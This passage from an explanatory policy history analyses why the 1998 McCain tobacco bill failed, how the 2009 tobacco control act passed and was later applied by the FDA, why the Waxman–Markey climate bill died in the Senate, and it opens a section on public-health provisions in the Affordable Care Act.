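OnTheIssues' *Senate Votes on 1998-161* lists the sponsors of the Republican additions, Gramm, Coverdell and Gorton, as voting no. Of the 49 Republicans who had voted to keep Gramm's tax cut, at least 35 voted a week later against ending debate on the bill that contained it.

The additions did not lose the bill any Democratic votes either. All 43 Democrats who voted for cloture on 11 June did so again on 17 June. The other two Democrats, Wendell Ford of Kentucky and Charles Robb of Virginia, came from tobacco-growing states and voted no every time, even though the bill's payments to farmers were meant for states like theirs.

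With Ford and Robb, the supporters would have had 59 votes. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who had backed the bill in earlier votes, was absent because of illness and could have been the sixtieth. But cloture alone would not have saved the bill, because a second obstacle also required 60 votes.

Opponents had raised a budget point of order, an objection that the bill broke the spending limits Congress had agreed the year before. The motion to waive those limits got 53 votes to 46, seven short of the number needed, and the bill went back to committee. At least four senators who had just voted to end debate voted against the waiver. Opponents could raise the budget objection because the package spent so much money. A bill that only gave the FDA new powers would have been less open to that objection, though it would also have had less to offer the states and farmers.

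The next day Democrats tried to attach the tobacco provisions to the annual energy and water spending bill, but they got only 44 votes. Using a must-pass bill did not help them, because the same majority leader controlled the floor and the same budget rules applied.

### Which explanation fits best?

Lott said senators had "lost sight of the original noble cause" of reducing teenage smoking and drug abuse. Mike Moore, the Mississippi attorney general who had filed the first state suit, blamed partisan politics and overreaching "by everybody". The bill was too broad to explain easily, and its many parts gave opponents many grounds for complaint. But conservatives opposed it even before the major floor amendments. On 20 May, John Ashcroft of Missouri tried to strike out its consumer taxes. The $1.10 charge was in the committee's bill from the start, and the industry attacked the bill as a tax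 in its advertisements.

The effect of campaign money is harder to assess. *Strong Link Shown Between Senate Votes Against Tobacco Bill* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 1998) scored senators on eight votes. Those with the lowest scores had accepted an average of $34,083 from the industry since 1987, compared with $8,108 for those with the highest. *Watch the Money, See the Votes* (Claybrook, 1998) pointed to another $2.6 million that the industry had given the Republican Party the previous year. Both groups were campaigning for the bill. The difference between senators is large, but it doesn't show that the money changed votes, since companies give to politicians who already agree with them. Many of the low scorers were conservatives who opposed any new taxes, and some represented tobacco growers. The industry's money probably had more effect through its advertising campaign, which may have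 made a no vote safer for senators who had taken no industry contributions.

Democrats suspected sabotage. Dianne Feinstein of California said Republicans had "loaded up the bill and then found reason to vote against it", according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*. An amendment meant to make a bill fail, often called a poison pill or a killer amendment, must win a majority and then drive away enough of the bill's supporters to defeat it. Two Republicans may have tried something similar in 1990 with Byrd's miners' benefits.

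The White House was watching for the same tactic in 1998. Its files on the drug amendments, which include *Potential Drug Amendments to Tobacco Legislation* (Reed and Kagan, 1998), also contain a warning about a school voucher proposal. The writer of the warning feared that Republicans wanted Democrats to reject the vouchers and take the blame for killing the tobacco bill. At least 35 Republicans voted for a tax cut in the bill and then blocked the bill, which fits this suspicion.

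However, the same votes could also have come from senators who disliked the bill but thought it might pass, and so wanted to make it less objectionable first. Some conservatives pressed Gramm to drop his tax cut because they feared it would help the bill pass. Whatever the sponsors intended, the amendments did not work as poison pills, because no Democrat abandoned the bill. But they used up time, took money from the health programmes and gave opponents something new to criticise.

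The loss of the original exchange explains more of the collapse. The settlement offered the companies relief from lawsuits, and in return they would have supported the law, or at least not fought it. The committee raised the amount the companies would pay by 40 percent and offered them much less protection from lawsuits. The companies withdrew, and their campaign against the bill made it a risky vote for Republicans. The Senate then removed the protection altogether. The timing also supports this explanation, because the companies withdrew before the floor amendments.

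Keeping the immunity that the settlement depended on might not have saved the bill, though. If 79 senators opposed immunity, a bill that granted it would have had trouble in the Senate even with the industry's support. The clean-air negotiators had an easier task in 1990 because few voters objected to giving a power company extra emission allowances.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

When the bill died, 36 state lawsuits were still open, and some attorneys general had already talked privately about a narrower deal that would bypass Congress. They reached one, the Master Settlement Agreement, in November 1998. It covered every state except Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, which had settled separately for a combined $36 billion.

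The agreement kept the parts of the 1997 exchange that states and companies could carry out themselves. The companies accepted limits on advertising, including an end to billboards and cartoon characters. They also promised the states hundreds of billions of dollars over several decades, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 Senate Bill 472*. The states gave up only their own claims and left smokers and other private plaintiffs free to sue, so the agreement did not need a federal law to override private claims.

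The measures that needed Congress, including a federal charge of $1.10 a pack and a federal penalty for missing youth-smoking targets, did not become law. Congress also declined to steer the states' settlement money towards public health. In 1999 Specter proposed letting the federal government give up its claim to a share of a state's settlement if the state spent part of the money on reducing tobacco use and helping tobacco-growing communities. The Senate tabled his amendment by 71 to 29 (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00053*).

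The most important omission was FDA authority. A contract between states and companies could restrict billboards, but it could not give a federal agency the power to set nicotine levels or review new products. The FDA had to defend its claim to that power in court, and Congress did not grant the power until 2009.

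## How did tobacco regulation pass in 2009 as a law about young people?

In 1996, the FDA issued a tobacco rule under its existing powers and presented it as a way to protect children. The agency was still defending the rule in court when the McCain bill failed.

### The 1996 rule and the Supreme Court

The rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18 and required shops to check the photo identification of buyers under 27. It also limited advertising in magazines with many young readers to black text on a white background. Redhead and Feder (2004), in *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, explain that a rule about minors could eventually reduce smoking among adults, because most smokers start as teenagers and the industry needs new smokers to replace those who quit or die.

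The FDA based its legal argument on nicotine rather than age, arguing that nicotine is a drug and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it. But makers of drugs and devices must show their products are safe and effective, which no cigarette maker could do. The FDA did not want to ban cigarettes, because it expected a ban would lead to a huge black market and more than 40 million addicts seeking treatment. It therefore relied on its powers over medical devices, which were more flexible than its powers over drugs.

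The tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule 5 to 4 in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. Writing for the majority, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2000) called smoking deaths "one of the most troubling public health problems facing our Nation". But she reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, the safety test would force it to ban them. Congress had passed several tobacco laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so she concluded that it could not have meant to give the FDA that authority. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that cigarettes fit the plain definition of a drug-delivery device.

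The rule's focus on children did not affect this reasoning. The FDA now needed a new statute with a test that would let the agency regulate an unsafe product without banning it.

### Negotiations with Philip Morris

In March 2001 Philip Morris, which had about half the American cigarette market, announced that it would support FDA regulation under a new law written for cigarettes. It wanted more predictable rules and wanted adults to remain free to smoke. It opposed any power to ban cigarettes or to make them so weak that smokers would reject them.

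Philip Morris's three main rivals, with about 43 percent of the market, said they would accept "reasonable" regulation but opposed the bills that followed. They feared that advertising limits would make smokers rely on familiar brands and so protect Philip Morris's lead. Philip Morris may therefore have had a commercial reason to support regulation, in addition to its stated reasons.

Some health groups wanted Congress to put nicotine and tobacco under the FDA's existing drug and device powers, which the agency had used for decades. Others came to accept a separate chapter for tobacco, as Philip Morris wanted, but still insisted on broad powers for the FDA because they thought a weak law would be worse than none.

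Health groups also disagreed with Philip Morris over how the law should treat children. Three bills in 2001 and 2002 would have let the FDA restrict marketing only to prevent or reduce tobacco use by children. Philip Morris preferred this limit and argued that the Constitution protects advertising to adults. Health groups replied that tobacco companies would challenge every restriction in court, because the companies denied aiming any advertising at children.

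In May 2004 Senators Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, and Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a compromise bill. It would let the FDA act when appropriate to protect public health, considering the whole population, but only Congress could ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids both supported the bill.

### The grower buyout of 2004

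Members of Congress from tobacco states wanted a buyout to replace the federal quotas that had kept tobacco prices up, but many opposed FDA regulation. DeWine hoped to win their support for regulation by pairing it with the buyout. In Convenience Store News' *Committee to Debate FDA Regulation of Tobacco Today*, he said that "the way to pass it is by twinning it with the tobacco buyout".

In July 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 to include FDA regulation of tobacco and a buyout for tobacco growers in a corporate tax bill, the American Jobs Creation Act. Under the Senate version, tobacco companies would pay growers $12 billion over ten years. The House version also included a buyout, but funded it with federal money and left out FDA regulation, according to California Healthline's *Conference Committee Approves Bill Without FDA Tobacco Regulation*.

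This difference made it easy for the conference committee to separate the two measures. DeWine said that would happen "over my dead body". But the chairman's draft included only the buyout, and House Republicans on the committee blocked Kennedy and Tom Harkin of Iowa from restoring FDA regulation, the Sun Journal reported.

One of these attempts would have given the growers another $2 billion and paid them over seven years instead of ten. Four conferees from tobacco states, including Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and Richard Burr of North Carolina, voted against it. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-State Lawmakers Vote Against $2 Billion More for Growers* (2004) attributed their votes to opposition to FDA authority. The Campaign was lobbying for that authority, but its explanation is plausible because the four were turning down more money for their own states' farmers.

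On 6 October the conferees rejected FDA regulation but kept the buyout, and they made the industry pay for it, as the Senate had wanted. McCain complained that they had removed the "lynchpin" that got the bill through the Senate. But senators could not reject the conference report without also rejecting its tax cuts. Kennedy's office threatened to use every parliamentary tool against the report, but an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Agreement Is Reached to End Price Supports on Tobacco* thought supporters could find 60 votes.

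On 10 October the Senate passed the FDA bill as a standalone bill by unanimous consent and sent it to the House (Pink Sheet, *FDA tobacco regulation burns out*), but it did not become law. The next day the Senate passed the tax bill without FDA regulation (Convenience Store News, *Senate Approves Bill Leaving FDA Without Tobacco-Regulating Authority*).

Tobacco-state members who wanted the buyout but disliked regulation would accept both only if they would otherwise get neither. The House's version offered the buyout alone, so they no longer had a reason to accept the Senate's combination of the two. DeWine and Kennedy could change that only by persuading enough senators to defeat a tax bill that many of them wanted for other reasons.

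The side payments in the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments were harder to separate from the regulation. An extra sulphur dioxide allowance was valuable only because Congress had capped emissions, so negotiators could not drop the cap and keep the payment. The tobacco growers' money would be worth the same with or without FDA regulation of cigarettes. Sponsors could have made the payments conditional on that regulation, but the conferees could have deleted the condition too. Passing the regulation first would have been safer, but tobacco-state members would have had to trust that the money would follow.

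### The vote in 2009

After tobacco growers got their buyout, health groups could no longer use it to win votes for regulation, but Congress still passed the law five years later. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) reports that the House approved a similar bill in 2008 and passed the new one on 2 April 2009. The Senate passed its version 79 to 17 in June, and the House accepted it.

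House conferees blocked the measure in 2004, but by 2009 Democrats controlled the House and President Barack Obama's administration strongly supported the bill. This was a larger change than any in the Senate, where the majority was almost the same as in 2004. The sponsors already had the youth theme and Philip Morris's support in 2004, so neither explains why the bill succeeded only in 2009.

The youth theme and the support of the largest company may still have helped keep the Senate majority together. The 2009 law was harder to attack as a tax increase than the McCain bill. The *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) charges manufacturers and importers fees that reached $712 million a year in 2019. At that rate, the fees would total about $18 billion over 25 years, compared with the $516 billion the McCain bill aimed to raise. The Act also left smokers' right to sue under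 state product-liability law unchanged, so senators did not have to vote for immunity.

The Act gave growers exemptions instead of more money. The FDA has no authority over tobacco farmers unless they are also manufacturers, and its staff need written consent to enter a farm. The Act also uses the formula from the 2004 buyout law to divide the FDA's fees among cigarettes, cigars, snuff and other products.

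The same public law changed the federal employees' Thrift Savings Plan and two federal retirement systems. These changes were unrelated to tobacco, and the retirement and tobacco provisions could each have worked without the other.

### Youth measures and general powers

The Act combines specific protections for young people with broad powers to reduce harm from tobacco. Congress put limits on both.

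| Type | What the Act provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Youth: flavours | Bans fruit, sweet and spice flavours in cigarettes | Exempts menthol |
| Youth: marketing | Brings back most of the 1996 restrictions and allows further ones | FDA must respect the First Amendment |
| Youth: sales | Requires rules on age checks for remote sales | FDA cannot set a minimum age above 18 or stop face-to-face sales by a whole category of shops |
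| General: product standards | Lets the FDA require changes to ingredients, smoke and nicotine levels | FDA cannot ban all cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero |
| General: premarket review | Requires FDA permission for new products | Exempts products on sale by 15 February 2007 and offers an easier route for close equivalents |

Congress later raised the purchase age to 21. The 2009 Act lets states adopt stricter rules on sales, advertising and use, and tax tobacco as they choose. But it prevents them from setting their own product standards or premarket requirements, so Philip Morris and other manufacturers face one national set of rules for product design.

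The Act's exemption for menthol fits poorly with its focus on young people. It bans cherry and chocolate cigarettes but allows menthol ones, as the 2004 bill would have done. Congress told an advisory committee to report on menthol's effects on public health, including among children, African Americans and Hispanics. It also left the FDA free to restrict menthol later, which postponed the dispute and meant the agency would have to face the industry's opposition.

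### Did the youth theme help or narrow the law?

Protecting young people gave Congress a reason to regulate the whole tobacco market. In the Act's first finding, Congress called children's tobacco use a "pediatric disease". It also found that virtually all new users are too young to buy tobacco legally. A less addictive cigarette could therefore protect teenagers who try smoking as well as adults who already smoke.

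The focus on young people also had a legal use. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts limits on outdoor advertising for cigars and smokeless tobacco, partly because they would have kept truthful information from adults. In the 2009 Act, Congress argued at length that its advertising restrictions were narrowly aimed at protecting young people. This gave the government a better defence against another First Amendment challenge.

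But the law would have been narrower if Congress had made protecting young people the test for using the FDA's powers, so it mattered that the health groups refused to accept the youth-only marketing test. Under the Act, the FDA must consider whether a product standard would help existing users quit as well as whether it would discourage others from starting. It does not have to prove that the standard would protect children.

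The Act's protection of adult access also fits the youth theme. One of its stated purposes is to keep tobacco available to adults while preventing sales to minors, which is close to what Philip Morris had asked for. But the youth theme probably isn't why the Act rules out prohibition. The FDA had already rejected a ban in 1996, even though it was then trying to claim as much authority as the courts would allow.

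The votes can't be used to measure how many senators the youth theme won over, because the Senate never voted on the same powers presented without it. The drafting history is firmer evidence that sponsors could use a popular theme to promote a law without limiting the law's powers to that theme.

### What the FDA has done with its powers

The youth measures took effect quickly. The flavour ban began three months after the law passed. The marketing and sales restrictions followed on 22 June 2010 and ended the remaining tobacco-brand sponsorship of sports and entertainment, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

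The FDA has found it much harder to change cigarettes. In 2022 it proposed banning menthol cigarettes and received 175,000 comments in three months. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) describes a Rutgers University study that found 97 percent were form letters opposing the ban. Nearly half used the same language as campaigns by Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, or its rival Reynolds American. The Biden administration then backed away from the proposal. Philip Morris had supported giving the FDA its powers in the 2000s, but its parent company campaigned against using them to ban menthol.

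Nicotine limits have also moved slowly. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a maximum of 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco in cigarettes, but the limit has no legal effect until the agency makes it final. Court challenges have delayed the picture warnings that Congress ordered in 2009. A federal appeals court struck down the first set in 2012, and a Texas judge put a second set on hold in January 2025.

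The FDA has used premarket review more. The Act let it extend its authority to other tobacco products, and it did so for e-cigarettes in 2016, as Counter Tobacco explains. Congress had not named e-cigarettes in the Act, so a law limited to the named products would not have covered them. By 28 August 2026 the FDA had authorised 48 e-cigarette products, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026).

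In its latest approvals, the FDA weighed risks to children against benefits to adults. It found that between 28 and 49 percent of people using Juul's new menthol pods had completely stopped smoking after six weeks, compared with 20 to 35 percent of those using tobacco-flavoured pods. It decided that the benefits to adult smokers outweighed the menthol pods' possible appeal to young people.

Courts have upheld some of the FDA's other decisions and overturned others. In early 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the agency's application rule. The judges treated the duty to submit known health-risk information as a requirement of the Act, which the FDA could not waive (Tobacco Reporter, *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA's Vape Rule*, 2026). In June the same court upheld the rejection of two companies' menthol e-cigarettes because of the risk to minors (Mathur-Ashton, *5th Circ. Backs FDA's Block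 On Vape Marketing*, 2026). But in August a federal appeals court overturned decisions blocking more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products, finding that the FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard amounting to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*, 2026).

The FDA has also relaxed its enforcement. In May 2026 it gave lower priority to action against some unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications had passed an initial review. The products remain illegal (National Law Review, *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance*, 2026). But officials told Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (*Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up*, 2026) that hundreds more could reach the market. On 28 September the FDA (2026) announced that it was considering changes to the application process, which companies were challenging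 in a Texas court.

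## Why did the Waxman–Markey climate bill pass the House and die in the Senate?

On 26 June 2009, four days after President Obama signed the tobacco law, the House voted 219 to 212 for a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions, which neither chamber had passed before. The bill's sponsors were Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Henry Waxman, who had fought for tighter car standards in 1990 and had since replaced Dingell as chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee. In July 2010 the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing a version of the bill, and the Senate never voted on it.

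### A cap and much else

The American Clean Energy and Security Act would have capped greenhouse gas emissions across most of the economy and let companies trade allowances, as power plants already did for sulphur dioxide. The cap would have covered 84.5 percent of US emissions by 2016, according to *Greenhouse Gas Legislation*, a Congressional Research Service analysis (Holt and Whitney, 2009). Covered emissions would have had to fall 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050.

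The same bill would have required large electricity retailers to meet 20 percent of demand from renewable sources and efficiency savings by 2020, and set carbon limits for new coal plants. Importers of energy-intensive goods from countries with weak climate policies would have had to hand over allowances, which would have worked like a tariff. Holt and Whitney warned of potentially severe problems under world trade rules. Other sections covered building codes, mortgages, and efficiency standards for hot-food cabinets and portable electric spas.

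Some of these parts, such as grants to makers of electric cars, depended on the cap because the government would have paid for them in allowances. Others, such as the building codes, could have passed without the cap. The bill would also have suspended state emissions caps from 2012 to 2017 and exempted greenhouse gases from several Clean Air Act programmes.

The sponsors dropped a fuel standard like California's before they introduced the bill, and they dropped aircraft emissions standards before the House vote. They also removed a scheme that paid drivers to trade in old cars, because Congress had just enacted a nearly identical one inside a war-spending law. As with the tobacco growers' buyout, a popular payment became law without the regulation it had accompanied.

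### Giving away the allowances

Obama's first budget had included cap-and-trade as a major source of federal revenue. House negotiators instead gave away most of the early allowances. The table shows the shares in the final House bill, based on Holt and Whitney's figures.

| Recipient | 2016 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity utilities and generators | 35.5% | none |
| Industries exposed to foreign competition | 13.4% | 6.7% |
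| Natural gas utilities | 9% | none |
| State energy programmes | 7.1% | 5% |
| Protection of tropical forests | 5% | 3% |
| Carbon capture | 1.75% | 5% |
| Other free allocations | about 12% | about 15% |
| Auctioned | 16.5% | 65.3% |

In 2016 nearly all the auction revenue would have gone to low-income households. The largest share of free allowances went to local electricity companies, whose prices the states regulate. These companies had to use the allowances to hold down customers' bills. Waxman and Markey (2009) acknowledged in *Proposed Allowance Allocation* that the utility industry had recommended the formula for dividing that share. The allocation for industries exposed to foreign competition followed a plan by Jay Inslee of Washington and Mike Doyle of Pennsylvania, two Democrats on Waxman's committee.

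Waxman and Markey's document lists industries rather than members of Congress, so it doesn't show which votes each share secured. A concession to farmers is easier to link to votes. Collin Peterson, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Agriculture Committee, had threatened to oppose the bill along with other farm-state Democrats. He wanted the Department of Agriculture, rather than the EPA, to run the programme for farm and forest offsets, which are credits for reducing emissions or absorbing carbon dioxide outside the cap. On the day of the vote, the sponsors added a title giving the department that role, and Peterson voted yes.

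The two kinds of concession had different effects on emissions. Free allowances changed who paid for the cuts but not the cap itself, as had mostly been true in 1990. Offsets let companies emit up to two billion tons a year above the cap in exchange for cuts elsewhere. Government and private forecasts suggested that offsets would halve the price of an allowance. But if a farmer earned credits for something he would have done anyway, total emissions would rise.

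Groups that wanted a climate law also criticized the free allowances. More than 60 percent of the relief sent through utilities would have gone to their business customers rather than to households, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Senate Can Strengthen Climate Legislation*. The Center called part of the bill "corporate welfare".

This bargaining produced a majority of seven. Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it (Skocpol 2013, *Naming the Problem*). If four of the eight Republicans had voted with their party, the bill would have failed by 216 to 215.

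### Kerry, Graham and Lieberman

John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort in the Senate. His first bill, written with Barbara Boxer of California, cleared her committee in November 2009 while Republicans boycotted the meeting. He then worked on another version with Joseph Lieberman, an independent from Connecticut, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. They hoped to attract more Republicans by adding support for offshore drilling and nuclear power.

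Graham joined Kerry and Lieberman on 4 November 2009 and withdrew on 23 April 2010, according to *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014). He objected to Reid's plan to take up immigration before climate. Kerry and Lieberman published their bill without him in May, when oil from a damaged well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico and coastal Democrats had become more hostile to drilling. Reid dropped the effort on 22 July.

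Investors seem to have thought Graham mattered to the bill's chances. Meng found that shares of the companies that had spent most on lobbying over the bill generally did worse than expected on the day it passed the House and on the day Graham joined the talks. They did better than expected when he left and when Reid gave up.

### Skocpol's explanation

Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the campaign for health reform, which went through the same Congress and became law in March 2010. She found that supporters of the two bills had prepared differently.

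The main climate coalition was the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which joined the heads of more than two dozen large companies with the leaders of groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They announced the coalition in January 2007 and published a negotiated, detailed plan for an emissions cap in January 2009, five days before Obama took office. Their model was the acid-rain programme of 1990. They expected some Republicans to support a cap if large companies did, and Skocpol stresses that they "simply assumed" this.

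Health reformers had no such success to copy. President Clinton's plan had failed in 1994, and they concluded that they had lacked organised support outside Washington. Unions and community groups therefore formed Health Care for America Now, with about $47 million over two years. It linked existing organisations in dozens of states, which could hold local events and press almost any Democrat in Congress, including those who already supported reform in principle. The coalition agreed on its demands in advance, chiefly a government insurance plan that would compete with private insurers. When that proposal failed, the coalition kept lobbying for the rest of the bill.

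Climate campaigners had more money, but much of it went into USCAP and national advertising. When Tea Party activists confronted Democrats at public meetings in August 2009, supporters of the cap had to organize a national campaign quickly. Skocpol concludes that bargaining with business would remain necessary but could not succeed without a broader movement.

Her comparison is useful because both bills faced the same President, Congress and recession. But health reform did not need Republican votes. All 60 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it in the Senate on Christmas Eve 2009, and Democrats used reconciliation to complete it after losing a seat in January. Climate legislation could not pass with Democratic votes alone, because some Democrats from coal and oil states were certain to vote no. The network that kept wavering Democrats behind health reform might not have persuaded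 senators from coal states, let alone Republicans.

Health reformers also made deals with industry. Drug manufacturers spent $150 million on advertisements supporting reform, according to Washington Monthly, about three times the budget of Health Care for America Now. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce bought $5.5 million of attack advertisements near the end, the drug companies spent $6 million on their own in response. Skocpol may be right that a movement helped, but the health campaign doesn't show that a movement would have been enough without the industry's support.

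### The recession, the President and the Republicans

Environmental leaders gave Skocpol two other explanations. Some said no such bill could have passed during a deep recession. More blamed Obama for putting health reform first or failing to lead in the Senate. She points out that these explanations conflict, since the first implies that the campaign should never have started and the second that it was close to winning.

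The House passed the cap and Congress passed health reform despite the recession, but the recession may have hurt the climate bill more. Health reform offered insurance to people who feared losing their jobs, whereas a cap works partly by raising the price of fossil fuels. Opponents told voters that the climate bill would eliminate jobs and reduce family incomes. Supporters responded by promoting "green jobs" and energy independence, but the public still grew warier of the bill.

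Climate legislation moved faster than health reform for much of 2009, and the House voted on it first, so the order in which Congress took up the two issues is also a weak explanation for the climate bill's failure. The delay may have mattered in the Senate, where Democrats lost their sixtieth vote in January 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown won the late Edward Kennedy's seat. But some of the sixty would have opposed the cap on emissions anyway.

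Obama's staff helped round up the last votes in the House, and an aide to Markey said the bill would have failed without their help. They were less active in the Senate. When supporters asked for more help, the White House chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to "get me some Republicans". The Environmental Defense Fund had won over some Republicans in the past but no longer could, and Skocpol doubts that Obama could have persuaded them either.

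The Republican Party's turn against capping emissions fits the evidence better. Most Republican senators had voted for the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments. John McCain had sponsored a cap on greenhouse gases in 2003 and supported the idea in his 2008 presidential campaign, but he abandoned the effort after the House vote. By July 2010, no Republican senator would support any version of the cap.

The sixty-vote threshold turned this into a veto. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes the Democrats as only a handful of votes short, but according to Skocpol, no version came close to sixty. Even a simple majority would have been hard to find. Ten Democrats had voted against McCain's 2003 bill, and if the same number had defected from the 2010 caucus of 59, the sponsors would have had 49 votes. Many Democrats had also joined the 67 to 31 Senate vote in April 2009 against using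 reconciliation for cap-and-trade.

### How much did lobbying matter?

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimated how much this lobbying changed the bill's chances of becoming law.

They first needed to know which companies expected to gain or lose. They used a prediction market, where people could buy a contract that paid out only if the United States adopted a cap-and-trade law. If a contract that would pay $1 sold for 40 cents, traders collectively thought the law had roughly a 40 percent chance. Meng's earlier paper sets out how to combine this price with a company's share price. Leaving aside other possible climate laws, the relationship is:

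company's value today = its value without the law × (1 + effect of the law × probability of the law)

Suppose the contract rises from 40 to 50 cents and an oil refiner's shares fall by 1 percent after adjusting for market movements. A ten-point rise in the law's chances has cost the company about 1 percent of its value, so certain passage would cost it about 10 percent. Repeating the calculation over many days gives an estimate for each company that doesn't rely on what the company says about the bill.

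The prediction market was small enough that a few traders might have distorted its price, so Meng concentrated on days with heavy trading and major political news. He also tested whether investors understood the bill's details. Manufacturers could qualify for free allowances if their industry's energy costs exceeded 5 percent of the value of its output. Industries just above the threshold gained value relative to those just below it, which suggests that investors had noticed the side payments.

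Meng and Rode then matched these estimates with lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more. General Electric was among the expected winners, and Boeing, Ford, Walmart and Marathon Oil were among the expected losers. The winners spent slightly more in total, but the losers' lobbying appeared more effective. The winners' higher spending was unusual. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2026) found that listed American companies spend an average of $267,000 a year on lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 on lobbying for it.

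Meng and Rode used a game-theory model, in which companies compete to influence the result, to estimate how lobbying affected the bill's chance of becoming law. According to the University of Chicago, they estimated that lobbying lowered it from 55 percent to 42 percent. That is a drop of 13 percentage points, or about 24 percent in relative terms, though the university's summary and Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, both give it as "13 percent".

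Meng and Rode attribute an expected cost of about $60 billion to lobbying. This is the $467 billion in climate damage that earlier research estimated the law would have prevented, multiplied by the 13-percentage-point drop in the bill's chance of passing. It doesn't imply that lobbying caused the defeat. On these estimates, the bill had a 45 percent chance of failing even if nobody had lobbied.

The 13-point estimate also depends on the finding that opponents lobbied more effectively than supporters. Meng's 2014 paper found similar returns to lobbying on both sides. Since both sides spent comparable sums, equal effectiveness would have left lobbying with little net effect. Meng and Rode suggest that losers may have organised better or known more about the bill's consequences, but they lacked the data to tell.

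Their model also suggests that more free allowances could have improved the bill's chances, especially if Congress had given them to companies in proportion to their losses. The bill already gave away most of the early allowances, but it sent a large share through utilities to benefit consumers. Giving more to the companies most opposed to the bill would have reduced their reason to lobby against it, but it would also have strengthened the complaint about corporate welfare.

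### Paying households instead

Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, proposed the opposite approach in December 2009, known as cap-and-dividend. Companies that produced or imported fossil fuels would have had to buy all their permits at auction. The government would have divided three-quarters of the proceeds equally among US residents and spent the rest on clean energy and related purposes. Their bill was about 40 pages long, while Waxman–Markey was more than 1,400.

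If the auctions raised $100 billion a year, $75 billion would go to about 310 million people. Each would receive roughly $240, or nearly $1,000 for a family of four. Fuel prices would rise, but most poorer households would receive more than their added energy costs because they use less energy than average. Skocpol favoured this approach because regular payments would give ordinary voters something to defend, unlike a discount hidden in an electricity bill.

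Equal payments have a political weakness, however, because costs differ by region. A household in a coal-burning state would face a larger rise in its electricity bill than one in Cantwell's Washington, which relies heavily on hydroelectric dams, but would receive the same cheque. Burtraw, an economist who testified before the Senate Finance Committee, thought some free allowances for local utilities could be justified because they reduced these differences. The senators the sponsors most needed to persuade came from the states that equal payments would have compensated least. The plan would also have given nothing to the companies that Meng and Rode would have paid to reduce their opposition.

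Collins was the only Republican to sponsor the bill, and it never came to a vote. Few voters had heard of it, so its failure is weak evidence of how they would have responded to the payments.

### Would a narrower bill have passed?

Earlier and simpler bills suggest that a simpler bill would not have passed the Senate either. McCain and Lieberman's 2003 cap got 43 votes there. In 2005 they added help for nuclear power and other technologies, and support fell to 38. A third bill got 48 votes in 2008, and its supporters claimed that six absent senators would have joined them. Even with those six, they would have been six votes short of ending a filibuster. In the summer of 2010, Kerry and Lieberman offered to limit their cap to power plants, but this did not win over any Republicans.

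The climate bill probably needed the broader package to pass the House. A bill containing only the cap would still have raised energy prices, but with less to offer the states and industries that paid most. The bill would have failed in the House if four of its supporters had voted against it, so the farm provisions alone may have made the difference.

Bundling did make the bill easier to attack. Surveys in 2009 and 2010 found the public growing more wary of omnibus legislation on health and climate. Each allocation helped one group and gave others a reason to call the bill a giveaway. Negotiators in 1990 had also handed out favours, but they were dividing allowances worth about $5 billion a year among power companies. The market for carbon allowances could have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the bargaining over it involved almost every part of the economy.

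Bundling also held back measures that might have passed alone. One section of Waxman–Markey would have set a separate cap on hydrofluorocarbon refrigerants. It failed with the rest of the bill, and Congress did not order a phase-down of these gases until the 2020 omnibus spending bill.

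## What became of the public-health provisions inside the Affordable Care Act?

The Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act, which the same Congress passed in March 2010, was also a package. It is known for expanding health insurance, and insurance dominated the campaign that Skocpol compared with the climate effort. The Act also contained measures on disease prevention and long-term care, which drew little attention while Congress argued over who would have to buy insurance and who would sell it.

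Four of the Affordable Care Act's public-health provisions fared very differently. Congress created a permanent fund for public health and then cut it five times. The requirement that insurers provide preventive care free of charge survived a Supreme Court challenge, but the ruling confirmed the health secretary's control over which services must be covered. The requirement that chain restaurants print calorie counts on their menus took eight years to come into force. Congress repealed CLASS, a long-term care insurance programme, before anyone had joined it.

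### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

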